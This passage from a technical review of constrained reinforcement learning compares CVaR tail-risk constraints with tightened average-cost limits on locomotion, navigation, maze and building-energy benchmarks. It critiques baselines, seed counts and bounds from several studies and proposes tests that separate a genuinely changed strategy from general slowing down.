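They first looked for such policies on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 38 single-seed training runs and four kinds of constraint:

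- a learned test of whether the agent can still avoid a violation, with reward pursued only where it can
- an extra input that gives the remaining cost budget, with a penalty in place of reward once the budget is spent
- SAC-Lagrangian with a multiplier that follows the tail of the last ten episodes
- a critic that predicts cost quantiles for each state and action

None of the 17 PointGoal1 policies that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated after training was tail-safe. Stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero, while CVaR stayed above about 130. They describe this as a failure of "constraint tightening", but none of the four kinds of policy used an ordinary expected-cost method with a tightened limit. They tested such a method only on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

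Their own method, OQ-SAC, adapts ORAC, which McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. OQ-SAC trains three reward critics and three cost critics. While collecting data, it shifts each action towards higher reward and lower tail cost, using the critics' most optimistic estimates. The policy's own objective uses average estimates and a constant multiplier λ for each task, so training never uses the limit of 25.

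The table gives returns on the locomotion tasks, with CVaR in brackets. The tightened runs had one seed each and the others at least three.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 (0) | 877 (1.0) | 2,656 (0.9) | 1,617 (10.7) |
| OQ-SAC with a mean-cost penalty | 2,948 (0) | 1,246 (0.5) | – | – |
| SAC-Lagrangian, d′ = 25 | 3,255 (597) | 1,164 (97) | 2,909 (6.1) | 1,273 (6.8) |
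| SAC-Lagrangian, tightened | 1,693 (≤ 25) | 1,000 (≤ 25) | – | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian, tightened | none passed | 1,319 (≤ 25) | – | – |
| WCSAC | 2,756 (0) | 1,016 (180) | −683 (4.5) | 481 (34) |

On HalfCheetah, tightened SAC-Lagrangian got 41% less reward than OQ-SAC. The gap more likely came from the rest of the training method than from the limit on average cost, because OQ-SAC did just as well when its penalty used the mean cost instead of the tail. On Hopper, both tightened methods got more reward than OQ-SAC, though with one seed each.

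In these tasks, a robot that runs just below the speed limit incurs no cost in any episode, so slowing down slightly is the right strategy and leaves no tail of high-cost episodes to reduce.

On the four navigation tasks, no method passed and no average return exceeded 8. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that a tail is controllable when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. One OQ-SAC policy stayed within the limit in all 200 HalfCheetah episodes, while on PointButton1 only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that the tail was controllable on every locomotion task and on no navigation task, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible. If their conclusion is right, the result depends more on the task than on the constraint, since any strict constraint should work where safe, high-return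 episodes are common.

The pattern in the paper's title, a safe average with an unsafe tail, appears only three times in its main results, each time with an agent that had barely learned the task. A better example comes from a single-seed side experiment that varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
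| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

With one hazard, the agent did the task well, and its mean cost must have been between 4 and 27, but its CVaR was 41. Tetteh and Fleming kept λ at 0.06 throughout. A larger λ or a tightened average limit might have closed such a small gap, so this task would be a good place to compare the two. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were safe, but the other six cost at least 177 on average, so the share of safe episodes is no substitute for CVaR.

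### A weak WCSAC baseline

The comparison between OQ-SAC and WCSAC used α = 0.1 and a limit of 25 for both methods. WCSAC met the limit on HalfCheetah and Ant, though its return on Ant was negative. Its multiplier was fixed at 5 for every task, while OQ-SAC's ranged from 20 to 30 across tasks. WCSAC's high CVaR on Hopper may simply mean that its penalty was too small.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, obtained a return of 2,846 with WCSAC on the same Ant task, so −683 isn't typical of the method. In their test, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 1,707 and a mean cost of 13.7, compared with 10.6 for WCSAC. WCSAC's policies also met the limit of 25 on average cost, so SAC-Lagrangian could have learned them under its own constraint, and the difference in return comes from training. Mean costs don't measure how either agent behaves in its worst episodes.

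Keswani and colleagues also derive guarantees for critics that make errors. If the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, a CVaR limit of d keeps the true CVaR within d + δ/√α, while an average limit of d keeps it only within (d + δ)/α. With d = 25, α = 0.1 and δ = 2, these bounds are 31 and 270. But this comparison again gives both constraints the same nominal limit. Tightening the average limit to αd lowers the second bound to d + δ/α, or 45, which is still higher than the CVaR constraint's bound but much closer to it.

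### Navigation with longer training

McCarthy and colleagues had more success on altered versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 400-step episodes, coarser simulation steps and a limit of 10. They trained ten seeds per method for 5 million steps, five times as long as Tetteh and Fleming did. The number after each method's name is its tail fraction, and the CVaR columns cover the worst quarter of episodes.

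| Method | PointGoal1: reward | Mean | CVaR | PointButton1: reward | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC, 0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 16.5 |
| ORAC, 0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 13.2 |
| WCSAC, 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC brought CVaR at a tail fraction of one quarter down to the limit and earned only 7% less reward than SAC-Lagrangian. Most people would call the tail controllable at this milder fraction. Tetteh and Fleming's failure to control it on PointGoal1 may therefore reflect short training, a stricter tail fraction or the original episode length, rather than an impossible task.

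The agents still seem to be careful in general rather than specifically in their worst episodes. ORAC at 0.25 had a mean cost 75% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's and a CVaR 68% lower, much as in the TRC study. SAC-Lagrangian also exceeded its own limit on average cost. On PointGoal1, WCSAC at 0.5 had a mean cost of 5.0, which is low enough to guarantee that the worst half of its episodes met its CVaR limit of 10. A SAC-Lagrangian run with a mean cost of 5 would also have met that limit, but McCarthy and colleagues didn't try one.

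### A maze with an unseen guard

The same paper has much clearer evidence of a changed strategy. GuardedMaze has two routes to a goal. The short one passes through a cell that costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't see the guard. The long route takes more steps and always costs 4. McCarthy and colleagues set the limit at 5 and α at 0.05, trained ten agents per method for 500,000 steps, and counted a run as successful if the agent settled on the long route.

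| | Guard in 15% of episodes | Guard in 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of the short route | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Mean cost of the long route | 4 | 4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian: successful runs | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| WCSAC: successful runs | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ORAC: successful runs | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The short route's CVaR is 20 in both settings. SAC-Lagrangian always took this route, which a limit of 5 on average cost allows. The successful WCSAC and ORAC agents took a different route, which slowing down would not explain.

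WCSAC often got stuck without taking either route. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that it overestimated the cost of the long route and stopped exploring it, a problem that ORAC's optimistic data collection addresses. They also report that ORAC converged sooner, but they counted each failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's six successful runs in the 15% setting averaged about 180,000 steps, against 230,000 for ORAC, so ORAC was more reliable in that setting but not faster.

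With the guard in 10% of episodes, a lower average limit would not have produced the long route. As in the three-policy example, a limit below 3.8 only makes the agent take the short route less often and otherwise stay put. Its CVaR would fall to 5 only if it attempted the maze in about 8% of episodes, which would require an average limit of roughly 0.32.

With the guard in 15% of episodes, an average-cost limit between 4 and 4.7 allows the long route but prevents the agent from taking the short one every time. An agent that commits to one route would then choose the long route. But the starting position varies, so a policy could take the short route from some positions and the long one from others. Such a policy could use the short route in only about 2% of episodes while keeping CVaR within 5, so the average-cost limit would have to be between 4 and about 4.015 to enforce this. An extra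 run of SAC-Lagrangian with a limit of 4 would have been useful.

A task with both a risky route and a safe one doesn't necessarily need a CVaR constraint. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid with a short path through pits and a long safe path. Each pit costs between 1 and 1.5, and the limit on average cost is 2. The path through the pits has the higher mean cost, so a limit on average cost is enough to exclude it. Two of the paper's agents met that limit and earned high rewards.

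### Preparing for a power cut

Researchers can use CityLearn, a building simulator, to check how an agent handles power cuts. The agent keeps rooms comfortable and tries to draw little electricity from the grid. Random power cuts affect about 10% of time steps. The agent can't prevent them, but it can charge a battery beforehand. McCarthy and colleagues set a comfort-cost limit of 720 per month and α = 0.05.

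| Method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR | Unmet energy demand in power cuts | Temperature violations in power cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The last two columns are proportions. WCSAC met the CVaR limit, but its mean cost fell almost as much as its CVaR (149 against 161), and it left more energy demand unmet during power cuts than SAC-Lagrangian did. It probably made rooms more comfortable in ordinary hours and prepared little for the cuts. ORAC had nearly the same mean and CVaR as WCSAC but fewer temperature violations during power cuts, a difference that CVaR alone would not have shown.

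A tightened average limit is a serious alternative to a CVaR constraint on this task. CVaR exceeded the mean by 73 to 89 for all three methods, so an average limit of about 640 would be a sensible first try.

### Circle2D: different routes, but hardly any tail

In Circle2D, by Eckel and colleagues, an agent starts to the right of a circular forbidden zone and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre. A corridor on the left lets it approach the centre without entering the zone. Each step inside the zone costs 1, episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. Higher levels add dead-end gaps to the circle. The table gives the mean cost for two of the four levels, with the CVaR of the worst half of episodes in brackets.

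| Method | Typical route | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Straight through the zone | 9.4 (10.0) | 9.0 (9.0) |
| CPO | Along the edge, without settling in the corridor | 7.0 (11.9) | 8.3 (12.0) |
| WCSAC | To a safe spot further from the centre | 0.3 (0.7) | 0.01 (0.01) |

WCSAC clearly behaved differently from TRPO-Lagrangian, whose level 3 policies incurred a cost of 9 in practically every episode. Those policies failed by exceeding the *average* limit of 5, not by having a long tail of high-cost episodes. An expected-cost method that enforced its limit would have ruled out this route.

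SAC-LB, another method in the study, keeps SAC but replaces the multiplier with a smooth barrier. On level 3, it had no cost and a better return than WCSAC (−14.0 against −15.4). On level 1, it was the only method that reached the corridor within the limit. On level 2, the agent ignored the zone in some WCSAC runs and stayed out of it in others.

Eckel and colleagues also measured the longest unbroken stretch of costly steps as a share of the episode. On level 3, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost per training step. But although WCSAC penalises the tail of the cost distribution, its worst stretches in the last third of training lasted half an episode, compared with a fifth for CPO.

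### Why authors choose mild tail fractions

Eckel and colleagues say they ran WCSAC at α = 0.5 because it performed best overall at that setting in the original work. OQ-SAC penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs, and McCarthy and colleagues used α = 0.5 and 0.25 for their robots. Developers of tail methods evidently find small tail fractions hard to train on these tasks. In McCarthy and colleagues' tests, lowering WCSAC's α from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced its reward by 5% on PointGoal1 and by 29% on PointButton1.

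This weakens the case for using CVaR to protect against rare disasters. At α = 0.5, halving the limit on expected cost is enough to guarantee the CVaR limit, so that is worth trying before training with CVaR at this level.

A mild setting can still change the route. In GuardedMaze with the guard in 10% of episodes, the short route's CVaR at α = 0.5 is 5.6, above the limit of 5, so a constraint on the worst half of episodes would also exclude that route. Training at a milder level than the one used for evaluation can also work, as OQ-SAC's locomotion results show.

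### Telling a new strategy from a slower one

If a comparison at equal mean cost shows that the tail-trained policy's costs are less spread out, the next step is to find out what it does differently. The experimenter can log these quantities on the same layouts:

| Measurement | General slowing down | Changed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Route | The same route | A different route, at least in some layouts |
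| Speed far from hazards | Lower | About the same |
| Time near hazards | Fewer visits, each about as long | Shorter visits, or a wider path around hazards |
| Behaviour after a costly start | Much as before | More careful as costs build up |

Suppose an agent enters hazards six times per episode and stays four steps each time, for a mean cost of 24. A slower agent might enter an average of 2.5 times and still stay four steps, while one that has learned to escape might enter five times and stay two steps. Both have a mean cost of 10, but only the second behaves differently once it is inside a hazard.

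A slow-motion control is easy to run on wheeled robots. The experimenter takes the trained average-limit policy and scales down its motor commands until its CVaR matches that of the tail-trained policy. If the slowed policy earns as much reward, the tail constraint has achieved nothing more than slower driving would. This doesn't work for walking robots, which may fall over when their commands are scaled.

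The most direct test is to run the average-limit policy on many fixed layouts, pick the tenth with the highest cost, and run both the average-limit policy and the CVaR policy on those layouts with fresh randomness. Rerunning the average-limit policy is essential because some of its worst episodes were bad luck, so its cost on those layouts will usually fall even though the policy hasn't changed.
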